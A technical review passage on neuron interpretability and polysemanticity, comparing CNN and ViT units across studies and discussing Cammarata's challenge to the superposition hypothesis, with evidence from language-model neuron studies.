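The polysemanticity score always makes two groups, so it doesn't count concepts, and a unit that responds to five unrelated things can score the same as one that responds to two. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise existing methods for this kind of fixed choice and for being tied to particular architectures.

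The score also doesn't account for the size of the groups. Suppose 49 of a unit's 50 top crops show dogs and have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, and the last crop shows something else and has a cosine of 0.05 with each of them. If the clustering puts the odd crop in its own group, the polysemanticity is 0.93 and the clarity is 0.48. A unit whose crops form two tight groups of 25, with a cosine of 0.9 within each group and 0.063 between them, also has a polysemanticity of 0.93, and its clarity is 0.47. Most people would call only the second unit polysemantic, but the two units have nearly the same scores.

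### ResNets scored clearer than ViTs

Dreyer and colleagues compared units in the last hidden layer of popular networks trained on ImageNet and found higher clarity in ResNets than in ViTs. They describe ViTs, along with smaller and less accurate CNNs, as usually less interpretable. This is the most direct published evidence on whether ViT units are cleaner than CNN units, and it suggests they are not. But the networks differed in several other ways that could have produced the gap.

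The most important limitation is that Dreyer and colleagues counted different kinds of unit in the two networks. In the ResNet, they used the channels of the last hidden layer, which have passed through a ReLU. In the ViT, they used the coordinates of the vector that feeds the classifier, which comes from the residual stream and so has no privileged basis. The comparison therefore sets the ResNet's most specialised units against some of the ViT units least likely to be specialised. It leaves out the ViT's MLP neurons, which are a closer match to the ResNet channels.

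Since these coordinates can be negative, each one is split into two units, one with the highest-activation images as its examples and the other with the lowest. This should favour the ViT, because a coordinate that is high for wheels and low for grass would count as two units with one concept each, even though the single coordinate carries both.

The networks also differed in width. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 is more polysemantic than larger ResNets because it has too few units for its concepts. Its last hidden layer has 512 units, while that of the smallest of their three ViTs has only 384 coordinates. By the same argument, that ViT should be more polysemantic than ResNet-18 even if attention made no difference.

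They also had to crop the images differently. For CNNs, they used a method that traces a unit's activation back through the network to the pixels responsible. That method wasn't available for ViTs, so they enlarged the map of the unit's activations across the patches and used that instead. In both cases, the crop includes every point where the map exceeds 1% of its maximum. That threshold is probably very loose for a ViT. If a coordinate is positive at half the patches, scattered across the image, the crop will include nearly the whole image. The extra background could then lower the clarity score without any change in what the unit responds to.

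Patch maps can also mislead in late layers because a token can contain information about an object elsewhere in the photo, as Khajuria and colleagues found. The patch with the highest activation may therefore not be where the relevant object is, so even a tight crop could show the wrong thing.

### Does the missing ReLU explain the gap?

Dreyer and colleagues attribute the lower clarity of ViTs to the fact that they often have no ReLU. They argue that a ResNet's ReLU makes it possible to associate a high activation with a specific input pattern. Without a ReLU, ViTs can superimpose concepts across units, making the units polysemantic.

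Suppose two concepts have non-negative strengths *p* and *q*, and a layer stores them in two units as *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. Without a ReLU, the next layer can recover both by adding and subtracting. With a ReLU, the second unit becomes 0 whenever *q* is larger than *p*. The inputs *p* = 1, *q* = 1 and *p* = 0, *q* = 2 then both give the activations (2, 0), so they can't be distinguished by later layers. Giving each concept its own unit avoids this problem.

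A ReLU doesn't force each unit to respond to only one concept, however. The mixtures *p* + *q*/2 and *p*/2 + *q* are never negative, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged, and each unit still responds to both concepts. Real CNNs with ReLUs also have polysemantic units, such as the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats and cars. Dreyer and colleagues themselves report many in VGG-16, an older CNN without skip connections.

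For the explanation, they cite the paper on capacity by Scherlis and colleagues. Its toy models support the idea that a nonlinearity can affect polysemanticity, but not a claim about ViTs and CNNs. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues complicate the explanation further, because in those models the ReLU made it worthwhile to store more concepts than dimensions. A ReLU may encourage concepts to line up with units while also encouraging superposition.

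Even if the explanation is right, it applies mainly to the part of the ViT that Dreyer and colleagues measured. The MLPs in a ViT usually use GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. An MLP neuron therefore has almost no negative range for representing concepts, so the explanation gives little reason to expect such a neuron to be less clean than a CNN channel.

If the ReLU is what matters, attention is largely irrelevant. ConvNeXt mixes positions by convolution but, like a ViT, has no ReLU just before its classifier, so it should look like a ViT on this test. A ViT with a ReLU at the end should look more like a ResNet. Dreyer and colleagues didn't test either prediction.

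### Training can change the scores as much as architecture might

The ViTs and ResNets also differed in training. Judging by their names, the three ViTs were pretrained on versions of ImageNet with many more classes, then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000. The named ResNet versions were trained only on those 1,000. Among the ResNets, a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer units than the original.

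Dreyer and colleagues studied the effect of training by fitting four CNNs to a small subset of ImageNet. One experiment added dropout of 40% of units. Another added a sparsity penalty, based on the average size of the active units in the last hidden layer, to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k^+}\sum_i |z_i|$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of unit *i*, and $k^+$ is the number of nonzero units. The table shows the scores in per cent with and without each change, where the penalty uses λ = 80. BN stands for batch norm.

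| Network | Change | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Dropout | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Dropout | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | Dropout | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13 (BN) | Dropout | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | Sparsity | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
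| ResNet-50 | Sparsity | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | Sparsity | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 (BN) | Sparsity | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Dropout made the VGG units clearer but hardly affected the ResNets. The sparsity penalty raised clarity in all four networks. The change in polysemanticity under the penalty ranged from almost none in VGG-13 to a fall of 24.5 percentage points in ResNet-34. A penalty on one layer can therefore change the scores greatly without a change in architecture.

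In these results, without dropout or the penalty, ResNet-34 had clearer units than VGG-13 but was also more polysemantic, at about 92% compared with 83%. So the finding that ResNets are clearer than ViTs doesn't establish that ResNet units carry fewer concepts.

The number of classes also mattered. When Dreyer and colleagues trained networks to recognise individual classes instead of distinguishing animals from objects, clarity rose in all four networks, by almost 15 percentage points in ResNet-50, and polysemanticity rose in three. It is unclear what this implies for ViTs pretrained on thousands of extra classes, but it is another reason not to attribute the whole gap to architecture.

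### Asking people to predict a unit's activation

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks by asking people about individual units, to find out whether larger models and datasets make units easier to understand. Six were CNNs trained on ImageNet: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-B. The other three were a ViT-B, a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-B.

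In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly. Two more images then appeared, and the participant had to choose the one that activated the unit more strongly. The unit's score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 50%. In one condition the reference images were photographs, and in another they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit strongly or weakly.

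Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each network. About 30 people judged each unit, and the full dataset contains more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. For the ViTs, they took units only from the feedforward (MLP) layers, which makes their study a better comparison of neurons with channels than the one in SemanticLens.

When shown photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between the networks were not statistically significant. Both the ViT and ConvNeXt scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. Since ConvNeXt is convolutional, attention alone can't explain the newer networks' lower scores.

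People could score 80% by knowing the answer in only 60% of trials and guessing between the two images in the rest. Taking those images from the extremes of each unit's activation range also made the task easier. Zimmermann and colleagues report that scores fell dramatically when they used images with less extreme activations.

Even without significant differences, the networks may not be equally interpretable, because a modest advantage for convolution or attention could easily go undetected. For example, if unit scores within a network have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Two networks' averages would then have to differ by about 4.5 points to reach significance in a single comparison, and by more after correcting for the 36 possible pairs.

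The choice of layers may have helped GoogLeNet, whose units all came from the ends of its blocks. In the other CNNs, many units came from convolution and normalisation layers inside the blocks, where activations usually have not yet passed through a nonlinearity. Dreyer and colleagues believe that a nonlinearity makes units cleaner.

Predictability is also different from monosemanticity. If a unit responds to cats and cars, its reference images may show both. When one of the two new images shows a cat and the other a lawn, the right choice is obvious, so the unit could have a perfect score despite being polysemantic. A unit for a subtle texture could have a low score even if it responds to nothing else. The study is therefore good evidence that ViT neurons are not much easier or harder for people to predict than CNN channels, but only indirect evidence about how many concepts either kind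 of unit carries.

### From nine networks to 835

Testing nine networks cost at least $12,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with an image-similarity model called DreamSim. For each trial, they compare both new images with both sets of reference images. Let $s_{++}$ be the average similarity between the more active new image and the strongly activating references, and $s_{+-}$ its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Let $s_{-+}$ and $s_{--}$ be the same two averages for the less active image. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

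$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[(s_{++} - s_{+-}) - (s_{-+} - s_{--})\big]\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that they fitted to some of the human scores. If the four similarities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.45, the expression in square brackets is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and *p* is above one half. If the references give no clue, the brackets contain 0 and *p* is exactly one half. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

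The automated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 when averaged over each network's units, and at 0.80 for individual units. Noise in the human scores limited the individual correlation to an estimated maximum of 0.82. A new experiment with 236 people then tested the units that the method rated easiest and hardest among those not yet tested in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. People found the group rated easiest easier, as the automated scores had predicted.

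This method partly penalises polysemanticity. In the cat-and-car example, half of the unit's strongly activating references show cats and half show cars. If a cat photo has a similarity of 0.6 to the cats and 0.3 to both the cars and the weakly activating images, its average similarity to the strongly activating references is 0.45. That is 0.15 higher than its similarity to the weakly activating ones. If all the strongly activating references showed cats, the difference would be 0.3. A person could avoid this penalty by noticing the matching cats and ignoring the cars.

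Zimmermann and colleagues then automatically scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, nearly all from a standard library of vision models. The network averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet ranked first. Because the automated study included all layers but the first and last, this result makes it less likely that GoogLeNet did well in the human study only because of which layers its units came from. Of the nine networks in the human study, the CLIP ViT, ConvNeXt and the ViT appear at the low end of the plotted ranking, in that order, so the convolutional ConvNeXt is again among the attention-based networks.

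Scores differed much more within a single network than between networks. In the ResNet-50, the 42 hardest units selected averaged 0.59, and the 42 easiest averaged 0.99. That gap of 0.40 is almost four times the gap between the best and worst of the 835 networks.

In the automated study, more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. Dreyer and colleagues found nearly the opposite: more accurate ResNets had clearer last-layer units. The results may differ because the studies used different scores and examined different layers, with the automated study covering nearly the whole network. Either way, comparing an accurate ViT with a less accurate CNN confuses the effect of architecture with that of accuracy.

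Zimmermann and colleagues also found that a unit's interpretability depends on the position and width of its layer, so a network's average depends on how its units are distributed across layers. A typical CNN has more units in its later layers, while a ViT has the same number in every block. Their averages could therefore differ even if each type of layer were equally interpretable in both networks.

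*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a newer human study. It analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, who tried to predict where in an image a concept would be active or to describe the concept. The concepts came from SAEs rather than individual units. Two ViTs trained on labels were more interpretable than four foundation models of similar sizes, including DINOv2 and CLIP. All six were ViTs, so the study doesn't help compare attention with convolution, but it does suggest that training can affect how interpretable a ViT's concepts are.

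### How many units a prediction needs

One can also ask how many units a network relies on when it classifies an image. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, start from the last hidden layer, where the score for each class is a weighted sum of the units' activations:

$$F_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j$$

Unit *j* contributes $W_{kj} z_j$ to the score of class *k*. Geng and colleagues rank the units by their contribution to the class that the network predicted. They then add up the contributions to every class, one unit at a time, until the predicted class has the highest total. The units included by then are the "selected" ones.

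Suppose two networks each give an image a score of 7 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". In the first network, three units contribute 5, 1 and 1 to "dog" and 1, 2 and 1 to "cat", so the first unit alone is enough to put "dog" ahead. In the second, three units contribute 3, 2 and 2 to "dog" and 4, 0 and 0 to "cat". The first unit alone puts "cat" ahead by 4 to 3, and "dog" leads only when the second unit is added. The final scores are identical, but the second network spreads its evidence over more units.

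Geng and colleagues also count a unit as "active" if its activation passes a threshold. They set each unit's threshold using training images for which the procedure selected that unit. The table gives the median number of active and selected units per image. Swin is a ViT that limits attention to local windows.

| Network | Mixing of positions | ReLU before the classifier | Active | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
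| ResNet-50 | Convolution | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolution | No | 9 | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention | No | 7 | 3 |
| Swin-T | Attention | No | 15 | 7 |

ResNet-50 clearly differs from the other three networks because a single unit is enough to reproduce its prediction in at least half of the images. ConvNeXt also uses convolution, but it needs slightly more units than the ViT. The numbers therefore fit the ReLU explanation better than they fit a difference between convolution and attention, though four networks aren't strong evidence. Width could also contribute, as ResNet-50 has 2,048 units at this point and the ViT has 768.

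The study's explicit comparison of ResNet and ViT encodings rests on much less evidence. After looking at example images, Geng and colleagues remark that the ViT tended to use more units for each visual concept, while the ResNet's encodings were sparser and more distinct. They illustrate this with six rows of images, two from the ViT and four from the ResNet. They offer two possible reasons, ReLU versus GELU and convolution versus attention, but test neither.

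Using several units for one concept is also the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one unit responds to several concepts. A network could represent "squirrel" with three units that respond to nothing else, or with one unit that also responds to trains. The first representation would look more spread out in this analysis, but only the second has a polysemantic unit.

Some units take part in predictions for hundreds of classes. One ConvNeXt unit was selected in at least 1% of the images for each of 534 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and one Swin unit met the same threshold for 327. Such a unit might respond to many unrelated things or to a single property that many classes share.

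The same uncertainty affects Geng and colleagues' clearest example of a polysemantic unit, which is in the ResNet, not the ViT. It responds to both fox ears and church tops. Geng and colleagues point out that both are triangular, which may explain why the network uses one unit for them. If the unit detects triangular points, it carries one concept, but a score like the one in SemanticLens could still count it as polysemantic because foxes and churches look so different overall.

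## Whether mixed units are caused by superposition

It can be hard to tell whether a unit mixes concepts at all, as the fox ears and church tops show. Researchers have also argued about this for InceptionV1's more famous unit for cats and cars. For years, most took such units as a sign of superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce that explanation, argued that it was mistaken. If he is right, a network can have many units that look polysemantic without storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

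### Two examples from InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2020 that InceptionV1's car detector fed into several units in the next layer that otherwise looked like dog detectors. The network had apparently learned a dedicated unit for cars and then spread the car feature across units for something else. This circuit made superposition persuasive because it seemed to rule out the possibility that a unit responding to both cats and cars is just badly trained.

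Mixing concepts in the same units could save space. Suppose four units each respond to a different kind of dog, and a car adds 1 to all four while a dog adds 1 to only one of them. A later unit that adds up the four activations, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU will output 1 for a car and 0 for any single dog. The four units then hold five concepts, which is superposition in the sense that Elhage and colleagues later studied in toy models, and every dog unit is polysemantic as a result. But this saves space only if something downstream combines the four units in this way, since otherwise the network isn't using them to store cars.

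### Splitting mixed units in CNNs

If superposition causes the mixing, an SAE should be able to undo it. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of the network. One unit in these layers responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three entries: one for each orientation, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve entry became weaker and the other two became stronger. This result fits Gorton's suspicion, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed experimentally that an SAE's sparsity can itself change which directions it finds.

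The SAEs also found detectors for curve orientations that no single unit detects. These detectors may not represent separate concepts, because orientation varies continuously. Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, can encode every orientation θ, and an SAE with a large dictionary could divide the circle these numbers trace into dozens of "curve detectors". These detectors are therefore weaker evidence of superposition than a unit that mixes unrelated things would be. Gorton presents all these results as examples and does not test systematically how common they are.

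In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split channels in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 without training a second network. They looked for channels that matter for two classes, then measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the activation for each class. This gives two lists of contributions, and they called the channel polysemantic if the cosine between the lists was below 0.5. Channel 1660, for example, matters for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two lists have a cosine of 0.47.

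To split such a channel, they sorted its inputs into those that matter mainly for the first class, those that matter mainly for the second, and the rest. Write *A*, *B* and *S* for what the three groups add to the channel. The new channels are

$$c_1 = A + S, \qquad c_2 = B + S, \qquad c_3 = S$$

and $c_1 + c_2 - c_3 = A + B + S$, which is the original channel, so the network's output doesn't change. Averaged over all the channels that met the definition, images of the first class activated $c_1$ at 114% of the original level and $c_2$ at −9%. For the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%.

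The two classes therefore activate the channel through largely separate routes, but this doesn't explain why both activate the same channel. Superposition is one possible reason. Alternatively, the channel might detect a texture common to cauliflowers and clock displays, and receive it through different channels for each class. Hesse and colleagues also chose the cutoff of 0.5 themselves, and channel 1660 falls only just below it.

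### Cammarata's rereading of the examples

In his essay, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that problems with InceptionV1's architecture cause the apparent mixing in its units, and that weak tools for looking at units make it worse.

The usual tool generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. ImageNet contains a great many cats and dogs, so the optimisation can add whiskers and fur that the unit doesn't need. According to a Chinese account of the essay by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata's team adjusted the optimisation to follow the paths by which real photos activate the unit. They also looked at what suppresses it. On this reading, the famous unit detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames, pointed car fronts and the jets of water from a fireboat all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. (The unit ends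 in a ReLU, so later layers receive only a zero for a ball, but the suppression still helps reveal what the unit computes.)

高 reports that the "dog" units detect whether an object faces the camera and has symmetrical sides. A car seen from the front activates them for the same reason a dog does, and the signal then continues to both the car and dog classes. The team traced this with gradients and by cutting connections. Cammarata adds that nothing downstream uses the combination of units in which the car was supposed to be hidden. This was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah showed. He never saw another and knows of no other published example.

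That seriously weakens the original case, which relied on a single circuit to show that the network's mixing of concepts is not accidental. The V-shape explanation seems less secure, because many objects contain a V and it isn't obvious why cat legs would activate such a unit. One could test this explanation with drawings of Vs and circles, as Gorton tested curve detectors with drawn curves of different orientations.

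### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes that most apparently mixed units result from "recursive generalization" rather than superposition. During training, a unit comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an image example from 高, a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli.

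Superposition would group concepts because they rarely interfere, so knowing one of a unit's concepts would reveal almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, a path always connects one concept to the next. But people can invent such a path between almost any two concepts. For example, someone who finds a unit that responds to dogs and broccoli could connect them by saying that both are found in fields.

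The order of events during training is a better test, because "diy" has to come before "do it yourself". Cammarata has watched neurons grow and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, and saw them extend to adjacent concepts. The evidence would be more convincing if people who had not seen the training could tell real growth paths from made-up ones.

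### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of its units. 高 estimates the share at 5%. Cammarata then retrained the network with architectural changes that the field had since adopted to help deep layers learn. With the same network size and training data, 99–100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret.

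The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so better tools can't explain all of this. But he made several improvements, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

Attention does not seem to be necessary. 高 names ConvNeXt, which mixes positions by convolution alone, as an example of a modern architecture in which more than 99% of last-layer units are readable. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, before ResNets, so there was plenty of room to improve it without abandoning convolution.

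Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible at every size. A small version might have one unit for all cars, while a larger one has separate units for particular kinds. He takes this as evidence against superposition, which he would expect to merge unrelated concepts when space runs out. In the toy models, however, concepts that always occurred together could also merge into one direction when there were too few dimensions. Different kinds of car rarely appear in the same place, but they share wheels, windows and backgrounds, so a network might do some merging of this sort while also superposing unrelated concepts.

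These results are hard to reconcile with the automated scores of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which InceptionV1 (under the name GoogLeNet) did better than ConvNeXt. This may be partly because they averaged over nearly all layers, while InceptionV1's problems were in the late ones. Their method also scores a unit by the visual similarity of the images that activate it most strongly. If a unit detects V shapes, those images will include foxes, flames and fireboats, which an image-similarity model may rate as dissimilar. A network with many units for abstract shapes or poses could therefore score badly even if none of them were polysemantic.

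### Neurons in language models

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a transformer, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts the two separately. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

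The 90% figure also depends on the cutoff for counting weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly on text about the ship and weakly on topics such as other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations in some smaller samples, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

A "strong" activation can be defined relative to the neuron's maximum or by its rank across tokens. Suppose a neuron's activation peaks at 10 and exceeds 5 on one token in 10,000. A cutoff at half the maximum keeps only those rare tokens, while a cutoff at the top 1% of tokens keeps a hundred times as many, most of them with much weaker activations. The same neuron could count as monosemantic under the first cutoff but not the second. There is also no fixed rule for whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one concept or two.

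Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided the problem of labelling neurons by asking how many of them a task requires. The task was to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after a subject like "The parents". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. Let *m* be the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. The faithfulness of a set of neurons is

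$$\frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where "none" means that every neuron has its average activation. If the gap is 6 in the full model, 1 with no neurons and 5.5 with the chosen ones, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also checked that removing the chosen neurons destroyed the behaviour. With their best ranking method, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, out of more than 450,000 in the model. (They counted a neuron separately at each token position.) That is about as few as the number of SAE entries needed for the same job.

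If the model spread each concept over many neurons, we would expect the neuron circuits to be much larger than the SAE circuits. But whether a noun is singular or plural matters in nearly every English sentence, and in the toy models, common and important concepts get their own dimensions while the rest share. Superposition is therefore less likely in this task than in most others. Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as identifying the state, in questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They could change the answer by altering these neurons.

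In Goodfire's companion study, Tigges and colleagues examined a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which each layer has many small MLPs and a router picks a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in, calling each group a "mode". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

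They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy when a neuron has a specific topic. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

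The low number of active neurons isn't by itself evidence against superposition. In the toy models, sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. A neuron could be inactive on 95% of tokens and still respond to five unrelated topics on the rest.

### What activates a neuron and what it writes

Most tests of polysemanticity look at the inputs that activate a unit. One can also look at what the unit does to the rest of the network. In Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation *a* is the product of two readings of the residual stream *x*, and the neuron then adds a multiple of one fixed vector *w* to the stream:

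$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + a\,w$$

Here *g* and *u* are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU that acts as a gate. When $g \cdot x$ is very negative, *a* is close to zero whatever the value of $u \cdot x$. When the gate is open, *a* can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add or subtract *w*. Very different inputs may open the gate, but the neuron's output is always a multiple of *w*.

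The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel does so by subtracting *w*, because, as Shone and Dunlap found, its gate is open only when its activation is negative. Earlier studies relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron is active, and a description of that type for this neuron doesn't mention John.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If neurons carried unrelated concepts in superposition, we would expect most activations to add a little of each, so the low rate is fairly strong evidence against this in these models. The figure counts cases, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. It also treats a neuron as clean if its output has one meaning, however mixed its inputs are.

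Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many units without the units being arbitrary mixtures. In their second post, they used neurons selected in this way to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

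### Superposition in the residual stream

Linsefors claims that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary when a model has spare capacity.

One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and she argues that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. If concepts have random directions in *d* dimensions and *k* other concepts are present at strength 1, the interference with any one reading has a typical size of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 40 other concepts in 768 dimensions, that is 0.23. If the neurons also mixed concepts, and this added independent noise of the same size, the total would be 0.32.

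The residual stream also needs compression more, because it has to carry the output of every layer. Her remaining argument comes from VPD, a Goodfire method for interpreting a model's weights, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs computed more things than they have neurons, VPD should have found more components than neurons.

A toy model appeared to compute 100 different ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which seemed to show superposition in neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs through the residual stream, and the advantage vanished without that mixing. This removes one example, but it doesn't show that neurons can't compute in superposition.

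Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features depending on context. But they agree with Linsefors about the residual stream. They argue that even with perfectly clean concepts, all information passed between layers has to go through a space with too few dimensions, which connects unrelated components.

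### Replies to Cammarata

Several researchers think the essay's conclusions go too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, quotes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Hilton's objection could hold even if neurons are clean, since one could label every neuron in a model and still not know how they work together. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

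*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gave a more specific reply, applying the sparsity test of Tigges and colleagues to 23 models. For each model, it measured how many neurons one has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose because the larger models have so many more neurons. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family that doesn't use a router.

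| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

All these shares are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had to keep. Their figure left out an MLP that is always switched on. Including it raises the share to about 18% under their rule, or 12% if one ranks all the active neurons together.

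Routers can also make neurons look cleaner than they are, because each small MLP receives only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

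These are good reasons not to generalise from the 7.8%, but they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main function. A larger model may need more neurons per token because it represents more concepts, each with its own neuron. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### What the dispute means for CNNs and ViTs

Nearly all the new evidence comes from CNNs and language models, so applying it to ViTs requires some extrapolation. A ViT's MLPs are simpler than Llama's, usually with no separate gate, but their neurons write to the residual stream in the same way.

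The most useful result for the comparison may be that Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times larger when they repeated their experiment with the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs in place of the neurons. They suggest that this is because the neurons have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. The ViT units that Dreyer and colleagues scored were also coordinates without a privileged basis. If vision models behave at all like Llama, scoring these coordinates instead of neurons could by itself make a ViT look far more mixed than its neurons are.

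InceptionV1 is also a poor representative of CNNs if its late layers had many mixed units for reasons that later CNNs have fixed. If a study found fewer mixed units in a modern ViT than in InceptionV1, the difference might come from ten years of improvements in training deep networks.

One could test what a unit writes in both architectures. In ConvNeXt, and in the bottleneck blocks of a ResNet, the last convolution before the residual addition is 1×1. Each channel that feeds into it therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector at each position, as an MLP neuron does in a ViT. (In a ResNet, batch norm rescales that vector by fixed amounts after training, and a ReLU follows the addition.) A channel that feeds into a 3×3 convolution has nine such vectors, one for each offset, so its output is harder to summarise.

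If Linsefors is right that the pressure for superposition comes from the residual stream, the widths of the layers may matter more than attention. ViT-Base has 48 MLP neurons for each dimension of its stream, and its attention heads also write to the stream. In the third stage of a ResNet-50, six blocks, each with 256 inner channels, write to a stream of 1,024 channels, which gives 1.5 per dimension, plus whatever the previous stage passes on. The third stage of the smallest standard ConvNeXt has nine blocks, each with 1,536 hidden channels, and a stream of 384, which gives 36 per dimension. By this count, ConvNeXt is much closer to the ViT than to the ResNet, although it has no attention.

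## Output layers and intermediate layers

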